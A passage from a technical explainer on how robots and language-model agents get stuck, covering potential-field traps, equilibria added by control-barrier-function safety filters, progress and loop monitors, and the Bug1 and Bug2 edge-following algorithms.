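3. Its matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue at any point where the force vanishes, so the curvature test always gives an answer.
4. It has the same maximum value, 1, on every boundary, which keeps the robot from running into anything.

Together these ensure that all starts except a set of zero area (or zero volume, in three dimensions) lead to the goal. For a round room containing any finite number of discs that do not touch, they gave the function explicitly:

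φ = f / (fᵏ + β)^(1/k)

The numerator f is the squared distance to the goal. The term β is a product of one factor for each disc and one for the outer wall. Each disc's factor is the squared distance from the disc's centre minus its squared radius. This product is zero at any boundary, so φ = 1 there, and φ = 0 at the goal. The designer chooses k, which is now an exponent.

Raising k weakens the obstacles' influence relative to the goal's and moves the unwanted stopping points closer to the obstacles. For the single disc at (4, 0), without the outer wall, the stopping point is at about x = 8.4 when k = 2 and x = 5.3 when k = 10, only 0.3 metres from the disc. This close to one disc, the others have little effect, and the disc's roundness makes the stopping point a saddle. Rimon and Koditschek proved that every such room has a value of k above which all the unwanted stopping points are saddles.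 The theorem also covers the two posts, so a large enough k makes the doorway passable.

Flat obstacles are harder. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, worked out how flat an obstacle can be before the guarantee lapses. When the attraction depends only on the distance to the goal, an ellipse is safe if

(long axis / short axis)² < 1 + d/r,

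where d is the distance from the goal to the ellipse's centre and r is half its length. An ellipse as long as the wall, 6 metres, and centred 4.5 metres from the goal passes if it is at least 3.8 metres thick. Comparing the bends directly, for an ellipse lying broadside to the goal, gives a limit of 3 metres, so the formula errs on the side of caution. The wall, at 1 metre thick, is far too thin. *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) likewise warns that the same function can have several local minima in some layouts.

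Paternain and colleagues also found that a round obstacle can trap a robot if the contours of the attractive potential are not round. This matters for a robot that follows a measured signal, such as the slope of a hill, rather than heading for a known position. In their example, the potential is x² + 3y², and the robot gets stuck behind a disc of radius 2 centred on the x-axis, 4 units from the goal. Moving the disc to the y-axis, at the same distance, removed the trap.

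For other shapes, if a smooth, reversible deformation turns the real room into one with disc-shaped obstacles, a designer can build the function there and map it back to the real room. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* does this for obstacles made of star-shaped pieces. A U-shaped wall is topologically the same as a disc, since each makes one hole in the floor, so the U doesn't have to contain a trap either. In 1988 Rimon and Koditschek called the general procedure "presently impracticable but theoretically unequivocal".

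### The map as the price

All of this requires a map. Rimon and Koditschek assume perfect information about every obstacle, which is needed to write down β. The value of k needed also depends on the layout. In Paternain and colleagues' simulations with elliptical obstacles, k = 2 was enough at the widest spacing tested, but the closest spacing needed k = 15. When k was too small, the robot never hit anything, but some runs ended 14 to 22 units from the goal. If somebody adds a cupboard to the room, both the formula and the value of k may be wrong.

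While moving, the robot only evaluates a formula at its current position, so its control is still reactive. The designer looked ahead beforehand, using the whole map to build the formula. The same is true of the robot at the U-shaped wall if it steers to reduce its remaining driving distance.

Paternain and colleagues partly avoid this problem by having the robot add each obstacle to β only when its sensors detect it. But they assume that once the robot has seen part of an obstacle, it knows the obstacle's exact shape. That is reasonable in a wood, where the robot can fit a circle or an ellipse to each tree trunk. It would not work for a wall whose ends are out of sight, because the visible part doesn't show how far the wall extends or whether it has arms.

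Other designers solve for the potential numerically. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* uses functions that satisfy Laplace's equation, which requires the second derivatives in perpendicular directions to add to zero. For the earlier potential, they were 25 and 1 at the wall. Laplace's equation doesn't allow both to be positive, so a trap of that kind can't occur. This method also assumes a known environment, because the solution at any point depends on all the boundaries.

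*Mobile Robot Navigation in 2-D Dynamic Environments Using an Electrostatic Potential Field* (Valavanis, Hebert and colleagues, 2000) relaxed that assumption by solving the equation again as the map changed. The program represented the floor as a grid of electrical resistors, with high resistance where there were obstacles. It calculated how current would flow from the robot to the goal and sent the robot the same way. The map could start empty, and a ring of sixteen sonars filled it in as the robot drove. The field is therefore free of traps only for the current map, and the robot may still drive towards a wall it hasn't detected yet. Each new solution covers the whole grid, so the robot does part of the planning while it moves, which takes computing time.

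### Learned policies

A *policy* is a rule that turns the current state into an action. In many robots, the policy is now a neural network trained by trial and error. These networks are usually continuous, so the ring argument applies to them as well. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the possible starts surround an obstacle and the goal region has no hole, no continuous policy can safely reach the goal from every start. The paper presents this as a new finding for safe reinforcement learning, though Rimon and Koditschek had pointed to the same obstruction for smooth control laws in 1988.

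In experiments by Zou and colleagues, a network learned to steer a simulated vehicle left around an obstacle when it started left of centre and right when it started right of centre. Near the centre, the network blended the two responses and steered straight ahead. This failure is more dangerous than the one at the saddle behind the disc, where the robot stops in front of the obstacle without hitting it. A small sideways error frees a robot from a saddle only if the error has time to grow, and a vehicle that keeps driving forward may reach the obstacle first.

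They repeated the test with a real mobile robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but hit it when it started in the centre. Their alternative policy outputs several weighted candidate actions and carries out the one with the highest weight, so it can jump from steering left to steering right. With this policy, the robot got past the obstacle from every starting position they tried. They do not report how many runs they made.

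In simulation, the dangerous starts occupied a band less than a centimetre wide, so the usual tests from random starts missed them. Random trials can also miss ordinary traps. Paternain and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each of five spacings in worlds that violated their condition, and 99% still reached the goal at every spacing. An engineer who knows where the left and right routes meet should start the tests there.

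This calculation is harder to apply to a learned policy, which seldom follows the slope of a potential and so usually has no landscape whose curvatures an engineer could compute. The engineer can instead search numerically for states where the network and the machine together produce no motion, then check whether small deviations from them grow or shrink. That search may miss some resting states, and it will not find repeating cycles, which can't occur in a robot that always moves downhill on a fixed potential. A network also has no setting like k, for which a theorem guarantees that some value removes every trap.

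Many training methods also use a second network, called a *critic*, which estimates the future cost from each state. *CACTO-BIC* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example with two local minima, one better than the other. An optimiser that starts from a naive first guess goes to the nearer minimum, so the true cost jumps at the border between the two basins. The critic smooths out this jump, and the resulting error near the border creates a slope from the worse basin towards the better one, so the policy learns to cross. The slope exists only near the border, so the method concentrates its training samples there. States deep inside the worse basin get no such slope in the first round of training.

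## Finding the traps that a safety filter adds

A learned policy comes with no proof that it will avoid obstacles. Engineers can add a *safety filter*, a component that checks every command before it reaches the motors and changes it only as much as needed to keep the system within a safe set. The filter works with any controller, hand-designed or trained. But it can stop a robot short of a goal it would otherwise reach from every starting point. Engineers can calculate where this will happen, as they can with a potential field.

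### Control barrier functions

A common type of filter uses a *control barrier function*, h, which gives every state a number. The safe set is all states with h ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h = 0. For the disc of radius 1 centred at (4, 0) in the previous section, a suitable function is h = d² − 1, where d is the robot's distance from the disc's centre.

By Nagumo's theorem, which *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) takes as its starting point, the robot stays in the safe set if h never falls at the boundary. A robot that ignored the disc until it got there would have to change its velocity instantly, so the filter limits how fast h may fall everywhere:

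dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ah, where a is a positive constant. When the robot is far from the disc, h is allowed to fall quickly, but the maximum rate shrinks as the robot approaches and reaches zero at the boundary.

Suppose the robot's command u is its velocity. Then dh/dt = ∇h · u, where the gradient ∇h points straight away from the disc. At every step the filter takes the velocity u_nom from the original controller, called the *nominal* controller, and solves a small optimisation problem:

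minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −ah

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the explicit solution. If the nominal velocity already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter reduces the velocity component toward the disc just enough to meet the condition and leaves the sideways component alone.

For example, let the nominal velocity be −p, where p is the robot's position, so that the robot heads straight for the goal at (0, 0) and slows down as it gets closer. With a = 10, a robot approaching the disc from the east along the x-axis moves as follows.

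| Position | h | Nominal speed (m/s) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Filtered speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| (5.5, 0) | 1.25 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (5.1, 0) | 0.21 | 5.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

### What the filter guarantees

A robot that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the nominal controller commands. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) states this theorem in a form that also covers machines whose motors set acceleration rather than velocity. For those machines, the starting speed matters as well as the starting position. The theorem also requires the filtered command to vary smoothly enough with the state.

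A safety filter provides this strong guarantee with very little computation. Given the obstacle's exact position and an accurate model of the robot, a filter would have made the robot in Zou and colleagues' test stop or detour instead of colliding.

The guarantee depends on the machine being able to carry out a safe command. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 1 metre from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) notes that a controller generally can't keep a system inside the whole set of permitted states, so the designer has to find a smaller set in which it can. For the car, that set excludes every combination of speed and distance from which it can't stop in time. If the designer gets this wrong, the safety condition may conflict with the limits of the motors, leaving the optimisation with no solution. Mousavi, Cohen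 and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive checks for this conflict in linear systems. Without such a check, the designer needs a fallback controller.

Disturbances weaken the guarantee, but *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a somewhat larger set than the original one. A designer can therefore leave a margin around each obstacle. The filter covers only the hazards that the designer included in h. If h includes a pillar but not trains, the filter would let a robot stop in front of the pillar on a railway crossing.

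### Where the filter stops the robot

The robot in the table comes to rest at (5, 0), at the edge of the disc. The nominal controller has only one equilibrium, at the goal, so the filter has added this one.

An added equilibrium has to lie on the boundary of the safe set. Wherever the filter changes the command, it lets h fall at exactly the rate ah. If the robot is at rest, h is not changing, so ah must be zero, which means h = 0. The filter's correction must also cancel the nominal velocity completely. Since the correction acts along ∇h, straight away from the obstacle, the nominal velocity has to point straight into it. For this robot, the test of Mestres and colleagues is therefore

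h(p) = 0 and u_nom(p) = δ∇h(p), with δ < 0.

The gradient for the disc is twice the vector from its centre to the robot. At (5, 0) the gradient is (2, 0) and the nominal velocity is (−5, 0), so the multiplier δ is −2.5 and the point passes the test. At (3, 0), on the side facing the goal, the gradient is (−2, 0) and the nominal velocity is (−3, 0), so δ is +1.5 and the point fails. The robot is already driving away from the disc there, so the filter has nothing to correct. At every other point on the edge, the nominal velocity has a component along the edge, which the filter leaves in place.

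To find out whether (5, 0) is a trap, the engineer checks what happens when the robot is slightly to one side of it. The sideways part of the nominal velocity carries the robot further round the disc, and the offset grows in proportion to e⁴ᵗ, so 1 millimetre becomes 10 centimetres in about 1.2 seconds. The point is therefore a saddle, like the one the potential field produced behind the same disc.

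If the flat wall from the previous section replaces the disc, the robot again stops at (5, 0), but now the sideways motion carries it back towards the middle of the wall, so the stopping point is a trap. If a is large, the trap's basin is almost the same wedge of floor as with the potential field, even though the filter has removed the long-range repulsion.

This test uses only the nominal velocity along the boundary, so it also works for a learned policy. On a flat floor, the engineer can follow the edge of each obstacle and record where the policy's command points straight in. For machines that can't move in every direction, the full condition is

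nominal motion = δ g G⁻¹ gᵀ ∇h, with δ < 0,

where g describes how the inputs affect the state and G sets how heavily the filter penalises changes to each input. The machine then stops where the available inputs can cancel its motion, which need not be where it is heading straight into the obstacle.

### Counting the traps

On a flat floor, Mestres and colleagues can say how many stopping points, or equilibria, to expect even when the equations are too hard to solve. If the unsafe set is a single bounded obstacle, the filter adds 2l − 1 equilibria for some whole number l, of which l are saddles and l − 1 are traps. The result assumes that every added equilibrium is either a saddle or a trap.

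The disc has l = 1, with one saddle and no trap. The wall has l = 2, provided the designer rounds its corners slightly so that the gradient exists everywhere. It has a trap at (5, 0) and saddles at the corners (5, 3) and (5, −3), where the nominal velocity points straight into the rounded corner. The paths leading to these saddles form the edges of the trap's basin. An engineer who finds only two stopping points on an obstacle has therefore missed one.

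If the safe set is bounded instead, as it is for a robot in a closed room, the number of added equilibria is even, and half of them are saddles. This rule holds only if the room has no pillars. If the disc is a pillar in a large round room centred on the goal, for example, there is only one added equilibrium, the saddle at (5, 0).

A safety filter can create a trap even in an empty round room. In one of Mestres and colleagues' examples, the room has a radius of about 3.2 and is centred at (0, 2), with the goal at (0, 0). Without walls, the nominal controller would reach the goal from anywhere, but it would take wide curves to get there. At (3, 3) its velocity is (9, 3), which points straight out through the wall, so the filter holds the robot there. This point is stable. The accompanying saddle is further along the wall, at about (3.16, 2.12).

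Both examples suggest replacing the nominal controller, which can work for round obstacles. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the robot can move in every direction and there is only one disc, a designer can always choose a linear controller that leaves only a single saddle. With the filter on, one controller can have a trap while another with the same rates of convergence has only a saddle. If the controller converges faster in one direction than in another, the designer should align the fast direction with the line from the goal to the disc.

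In another system, the filter creates a trap for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. The obstacle is half of a thick ring with rounded ends, much like the U-shaped wall, with its open side facing away from the goal. The system has two state variables but only one input, so the controller can push the state only along one fixed direction. It can hold the state still only where the system's drift lies along that direction. Those points form a line that the designer can't change, and the trap is where this line meets the inner face of the half ring, at about (3.16, 7.62). Mestres and colleagues point out that a nonlinear controller might still avoid it.

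### Why retuning the barrier function does not help

*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability from the Choice of Control Barrier* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) proves that an engineer can't move a trap by choosing a different barrier function for the same obstacle. Any two suitable barrier functions for the same safe set are zero on its edge and positive inside it, so at any given place on the edge their gradients have the same direction and differ only in length.

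For example, multiplying the disc's h by one plus the squared distance to the goal gives another barrier function. At (5, 0), the gradient grows from (2, 0) to (52, 0) and the multiplier shrinks from −2.5 to about −0.1, but it is still negative, so the robot still stops there. Changing α doesn't move the stopping point either, because every permitted α is zero at the boundary. A larger a only lets the robot approach faster before it slows down.

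Stability is also unchanged, although Chen and colleagues prove this only for barrier functions related in certain ways, such as when one is the other multiplied by a positive function. A filter therefore has no equivalent of the exponent k in navigation functions, which a designer can raise to remove traps.

Changing the safe set does move the stopping points. The U-shaped wall at the start fits inside a disc of radius 2.5 metres whose edge is 1 metre from the goal. If the designer declares the whole disc unsafe, the only stopping point for a robot heading straight for the goal from outside the disc is a saddle. But the robot can no longer use the floor inside the disc, and the designer must know the shape of the U in advance.

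### Cycles and runaway states

The choice of α does affect whether a robot can get stuck in a repeating cycle. Mestres and colleagues show that, on a flat floor with finitely many obstacles, a large enough α rules out cycles, so every robot whose path stays bounded settles at the goal or at one of the equilibria that the filter adds.

In three dimensions, no choice of a is guaranteed to work. Their example is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), with the goal at the origin. The nominal motion shrinks the first coordinate at rate 1 and the other two at rate 6, and rotates about the first axis. On a circle around the far side of the ball, where the first coordinate is 2.4, the filter cancels everything except the rotation, so the system circles forever. Because the circle lies on the ball's boundary, changing h or α can't remove it.

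A small push along the surface ends the cycle, so the cycle is not itself a trap. A push towards the axis sends the system to a stable stopping point at (3, 0, 0), and a push the other way sends it round the ball to the goal. The circle is the border between the two basins of attraction.

A filter can also make part of the state grow without limit. Choi and colleagues show that this can happen to variables that the safety condition does not control directly, even when the nominal controller alone would keep them bounded. For example, when a two-wheeled balancing robot tips forward, it has to drive forward to bring its wheels back under its body. If a filter caps its forward speed, the robot may fall over while staying within the limit. Choi and colleagues give conditions that a designer can check in advance to rule out such unbounded growth. For a round pillar and a robot that can move in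 every direction, a large enough value of a keeps the path bounded.

### Remedies inside the filter

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) first drew attention to these stable stopping points in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. They studied a combined program instead of a filter on top of a finished controller. The program finds the smallest command that satisfies the safety condition and reduces a Lyapunov function V, the bowl-shaped measure of distance from the goal. If the two requirements conflict, the program relaxes the one on V.

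Their example uses V = 3x² + ½y² and a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The robot gets stuck on top of the disc, at (0, 4.5), where the contour of V bends twice as sharply as the disc's edge. It fails to reach the goal even when it starts at (4, 4), well away from the disc. Paternain and colleagues found the same geometry for potential fields with contours that are not round.

One remedy is to change the weighting G in the optimisation's objective. G appears in the test, so changing it can move the stopping points, whereas changing h or α cannot. Suppose the obstacle is an ellipse centred at (4, 0), 1 metre thick and 6 metres wide, lying across the robot's path. With equal weights, (4.5, 0) is a trap. If the filter penalises squared changes along the path 36 times as heavily as squared changes across it, the correction points away from the ellipse's centre rather than at right angles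 to the ellipse's surface. A robot slightly off the axis then moves further off it, and the trap becomes a saddle. The designer has to know the ellipse's shape and orientation to choose the weights, and a second obstacle may need different weights.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021), by Tan and Dimarogonas, modifies the combined program, which can also stop the system in the interior of the safe set because it can relax the requirement on V. The modified version removes all unwanted interior equilibria and needs only a valid Lyapunov function and a valid barrier function. On the boundary, it removes only equilibria where the inputs have no immediate effect on h. The guarantee does not cover (5, 0), because the robot's velocity changes h directly there. The goal is also stable only for starting points close enough to it.

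Reis and colleagues propose rotating V around the goal while the robot moves. They add a constraint to the program that keeps the slope of V from lining up with the slope of h near the obstacle, so the robot's attraction to the goal never points straight into the disc. They prove that no boundary equilibria remain if the inputs can move the state in every direction, the barrier function is convex, and V is not perfectly round, since rotating a round V would not change it. In their simulations, all the plotted paths reached the goal, including those that had previously ended on top of the disc.

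The proof does not show that the robots reach the goal. If all the robots start with V in the same orientation, the ring argument from the previous section still applies, so either the robots fail to reach the goal from some starts or the command jumps somewhere.

A designer can accept such a jump and switch between nominal controllers while the filter stays on. At the flat wall, the first controller could head for (6, 5), north-east of the wall's end. Its velocity never points straight into the wall's eastern face, so a robot that reaches the face slides north and clears the corner. A second controller then drives the robot to the goal along a clear straight line. The robot must remember which controller is active, or it may switch back too early and return to the trap. The designer should run the equilibrium test on each controller separately. Choosing (6, 5) also requires knowing where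 the wall ends.

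## Detecting a stuck controller and escaping without a planner

Most of the remedies so far require knowing the obstacle's shape in advance. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have that information, but it can detect that it has stopped making progress and then do something its normal control rule would not.

No algorithm on a real robot always succeeds, so Gat asks designers to aim for controllers that "fail cognizantly", meaning that they always detect their own failures so another part of the system can take corrective action. The robot at the back of the U-shaped wall doesn't detect its failure. Its distance to the goal stays at 2 metres, but its control loop doesn't check for lack of progress.

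### Progress monitors

A *progress monitor* is a run-time check that reports when a controller has stopped approaching its goal. A very simple one compares the robot's position now with its position a short time ago. Park, Lee and Son (2005), in *Real-Time Path Planning in Unknown Environments Using a Virtual Hill*, declare a robot trapped if

|p(t) − p(t − T)| ≤ S,

where p is the position, T is the length of the time window and S is a very small distance. This detects a robot at rest, but it can miss one that drives in circles. On a circle 2 metres across, the two positions are always the same distance apart, so the test raises an alarm only if T is close to a whole number of laps.

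A monitor that records the shortest distance to the goal so far does not have this weakness. It raises an alarm if the robot has not reduced that distance in the last W seconds, whether the robot is standing still, circling or shuttling back and forth. But it can also raise an alarm during a successful detour, because the robot may take longer than W seconds to get closer to the goal than before. From the middle of the back wall, the robot in the U has to drive about 7.4 metres before it is again within 2 metres of the goal. At half a metre per second this takes about 15 seconds, and a monitor with a shorter window would interrupt the escape. The designer should therefore suspend the monitor during an escape or give it a longer window.

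A monitor can also track the angle between the robot's direction of travel and the direction to the goal. When the angle exceeds 90 degrees, the distance to the goal is growing, so this monitor is an instantaneous version of the previous one. It reacts sooner but gives more false alarms, and it can't detect a robot that is standing still. The angle never exceeds 90 degrees when a robot slides round a disc, but it does almost at once when a robot moves outwards along a flat wall.

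If the robot has no useful measure of distance, the monitor can divide the floor into cells and count how often the robot returns to each one. Software agents can count repeated states or actions in the same way.

### How long to wait

A longer detection window gives fewer false alarms but makes a trapped robot wait longer. Suppose a delivery robot pauses 200 times a day for harmless reasons, such as people crossing its path, and the lengths of these pauses are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 seconds. If the window is W seconds long, a fraction e^(−W/5) of the pauses outlast it and set off a false alarm. Each false alarm leads to 20 seconds of unnecessary manoeuvring. The robot also gets truly trapped four times a day and waits W seconds each time before the alarm goes off.

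| Window W (s) | False alarms per day | Time lost to false alarms (s) | Time waiting in traps (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 | 1,472 | 20 | 1,492 |
| 10 | 27 | 541 | 40 | 581 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 73 | 80 | 153 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| 60 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 240 | 240 |

The total is lowest with a window of 5 ln 200, or about 26 seconds. If a second in a trap counts ten times as much as a second of manoeuvring, the best window falls to 15 seconds, which gives ten false alarms a day.

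Where waiting is dangerous, the detection window must be short enough to leave time to escape. The car on the railway crossing had 60 seconds until the train came and needed 6 to clear the track, so a window longer than 54 seconds would be useless there, however few false alarms it gave.

### Loops in language-model agents

Most language-model agents have no measured distance to their goal, so their monitors check for repetition. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used an early rule of this kind. Its agent, built on GPT-3, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator that signals only whether a task is complete. The rule stopped an attempt if the agent repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote a short account of its mistake, the program reset the simulator, and the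 agent tried again with its last three accounts in its prompt.

Over 12 rounds of trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. A baseline agent with the same detection rule and resets, but no written accounts, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials, so the accounts mattered as well as the detection. The resets also helped, but few robots can count on them, because a reset amounts to lifting the robot out of the U and putting it back at the start.

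Later rules use similar thresholds. OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row, according to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The web agents tested in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) halt after repeating an action more than three times on the same observation. Rules like these miss an agent that alternates between two actions. A monitor can catch that pattern by searching for repeated short sequences, as *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) suggests.

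The monitor should compare results as well as actions. In the *DeLoop* runs, about 30% of the repeated calls by the model Qwen3-8B returned something new, for example because the agent had changed something in between. A monitor that compared only actions would have flagged these useful calls too.

Published loop rates depend heavily on the definition of a loop. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if even one tool call repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. They tested Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks. The model looped in 29.0% of runs when given its full history, and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps to save space. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the same call with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns. Two models,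 identified only by letters, did this in 12.4% and 28.9% of samples.

Larger models tend to loop less. Qwen3-32B looped in 38.5% of runs with summaries, and *TIDE* (2026) reports the same trend within model families. Stronger agents may also recover on their own. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), agents move between Wikipedia pages, and returning to a page counts as a loop. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks but recovered in 62% of those cases, so a single revisit is weak evidence that it was stuck. On medium tasks, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each looped 73% of the time and recovered in only 29% and 17% of cases, respectively.

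Some agents loop because they lose the record of what they have already done. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 300 decision points from Qwen3-8B's runs and sampled the next action with and without the record of the last completed call. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with summaries, the failure rate was 48% in runs with a loop and 12% in runs without one. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

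Chen and colleagues' training method gives a better test. They trained each model to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop to the one it had been repeating. For Qwen3-8B, the loop rate with summaries fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For Qwen3-32B, the loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and the success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Apparently, looping had caused some of the larger model's failures, but in the smaller model it was mostly a symptom of other problems. The smaller model had partly learned to finish sooner, since at points where it had previously looped, it now ended the task 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

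Detecting that an agent was stuck achieved little without a good alternative action. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 25.1% with no intervention, 24.3% when a monitor made it criticise itself during the run, and 23.7% with a simple reminder. When a program refused repeated calls, the success rate was 25.3%, and in 71.3% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made. Shinn and colleagues gave their agent a fresh start after each criticism, so these results do not contradict theirs.

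### Random motion

A trapped robot can switch off the attraction of the goal and move at random for a while. Suppose it is at the middle of the 6-metre flat wall from the potential-field example and steps left or right along the wall with equal probability. With 10-centimetre steps, it takes an average of (3/0.1)² = 900 steps, or 90 metres of driving, to reach an end 3 metres away. With 1-metre steps, it takes an average of 9 steps, or 9 metres. Doubling the length of the wall quadruples either average. If the attraction stays on, it keeps pulling the robot back to the middle and the escape takes much longer.

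Random motion works better at a saddle point or in a fragile cycle, where a small push is enough to escape. Its effect on language-model agents is less clear. Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, from zero to 0.7. The loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3%, but the success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. They ran the 300 tasks only once at the higher setting, so the gain in success could be chance.

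### A virtual hill

Park and colleagues describe their escape method as placing a temporary hill over the trap. When their monitor raises an alarm, the program replaces the goal's attraction with the force

F = k₁ e_t − 2k₂ρ e_n.

Here e_t is a unit vector along the obstacle's edge, e_n is a unit vector pointing from the obstacle to the robot, ρ is the distance between them, and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The first term drives the robot along the edge, in a direction chosen from the goal's position, and the second keeps it from drifting away. The obstacle's usual repulsion stays on. Only the first term acts along the edge, so nothing can cancel it. The robot therefore can't come to rest while the hill is active, and in practice it follows the edge.

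This argument rules out a new stopping point but does not prove that the robot reaches the goal, because it could still circle an obstacle forever. Park and colleagues give an exact rule for when to raise the hill but none for deciding that the robot has escaped. In their experiments, the robot could detect obstacles up to 1.5 metres away. It got trapped in a closed aisle without the hill, but reached the goal in the four runs they show with the hill. They chose the settings by trial and error and do not report success rates.

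### Bug1 and Bug2

Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, worked out a rule for when a robot should leave an obstacle's edge and proved that a robot following it reaches the goal. Their robot is a point on a flat floor with obstacles of any shape but finite size. It knows its own coordinates and the goal's, detects obstacles only by touch, and can store just a few numbers. When it hits an obstacle, it always turns the same way, say left.

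The first algorithm, Bug1, is very thorough:

1. Drive straight towards the goal. On hitting an obstacle, store the hit point.
2. Follow the edge all the way round to the hit point, and record the point on the edge closest to the goal.
3. If the straight line from that closest point to the goal leads into the obstacle, stop, because the goal is unreachable.
4. Otherwise take the shorter way along the edge to the closest point, and return to step 1.

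Bug2 keeps to the straight line between the start and the goal:

1. Drive along the line towards the goal. On hitting an obstacle, store the hit point.
2. Follow the edge until it meets the line at a point closer to the goal than the hit point, with the way ahead clear of the obstacle at that point. Then return to step 1.
3. If the robot gets back to the hit point without finding such a place, stop, because the goal is unreachable.

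Both algorithms work because the robot always leaves an obstacle at a point closer to the goal than the point where it hit the obstacle. With Bug1, the robot never returns to an obstacle it has left. With Bug2, it may return, but never to the same hit point, and the number of hit points is finite because the line crosses the obstacles a finite number of times. Both algorithms meet Gat's requirement because the robot can tell when the task is impossible.

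If D is the straight-line distance from start to goal and pᵢ is the perimeter of obstacle i, the path is never longer than

- Bug1: D + 1.5 Σ pᵢ
- Bug2: D + ½ Σ nᵢpᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of times the line crosses the edge of obstacle i. The sum for Bug1 covers the obstacles that lie at least partly within a distance D of the goal, and the sum for Bug2 covers those on the line.

For the U-shaped wall, D is 8 metres. The wall is thin and 10 metres long, so its perimeter, counting both faces, is 20 metres. With either algorithm, the robot drives 6 metres and hits the middle of the back wall. With Bug2, it turns left, follows the inside of the U to the tip of an arm and comes back along the outside. After following the wall for 10 metres, it meets the line again behind the back wall, then drives the last 2 metres to the goal. With Bug1, it first makes the full 20-metre circuit, then follows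 the wall for another 10 metres to the point closest to the goal, which is also behind the back wall.

| Route past the U | Length (m) | Guaranteed maximum (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route, with a map | 9.4 | – |
| Bug2 | 18 | 28 |
| Bug1 | 38 | 38 |

Bug2 can do worse in a maze. If the line from start to goal crosses an obstacle's edge ten times, the worst-case bound is five circuits of the obstacle, though in Lumelsky and Stepanov's example of this kind the robot drives no stretch more than three times. Such repeats happen only if the start or the goal lies inside the outline of a string pulled tight around the obstacle. A third algorithm, BugM1, begins like Bug2 and switches to the more conservative Bug1 when it detects a risk of repeats. With BugM1, the robot never passes the same point on an edge more than three times.

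Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no algorithm with such limited information can guarantee a path much shorter than D + Σ pᵢ. Their proof puts the robot at the closed end of a long corridor that opens away from the goal. After the robot reaches the goal, they delete every stretch of wall it did not touch. The robot would have driven the same path without them, and the length of that path is at least about D plus the perimeter of the remaining walls.

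The ring argument does not apply to Bug1 and Bug2, because their commands also depend on stored information, such as where the robot hit the obstacle.

The proofs assume perfect positioning, as *Principles of Robot Motion* states. A real robot's position estimate drifts, so it may fail to recognise the hit point and keep circling. Bug1 is somewhat less demanding because it needs only the distance and direction to the goal. Moving obstacles also invalidate the proofs. The method does not extend to flying robots, because in three dimensions there are infinitely many ways round an obstacle, not just left and right.

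### Switching with hysteresis

*Hysteresis* means using different conditions for entering and leaving a mode. In Bug2, for example, the robot starts following an edge when something blocks the line, and stops only when it is closer to the goal than it was when it started following. If it resumed its normal rule as soon as the way ahead was clear, it would leave the inside of the U and drive straight back in.

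*Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (Mengers and Brock, 2026) combines hysteresis with a way of mixing objectives. When the gradients of two objectives conflict, the controller keeps the stronger gradient and removes any component of the weaker one that lies along it. The remainder lies in the *nullspace* of the stronger gradient, the directions in which a small movement leaves the stronger objective unchanged. As the robot moves, the controller recomputes the order of priority from the current strengths of the gradients.

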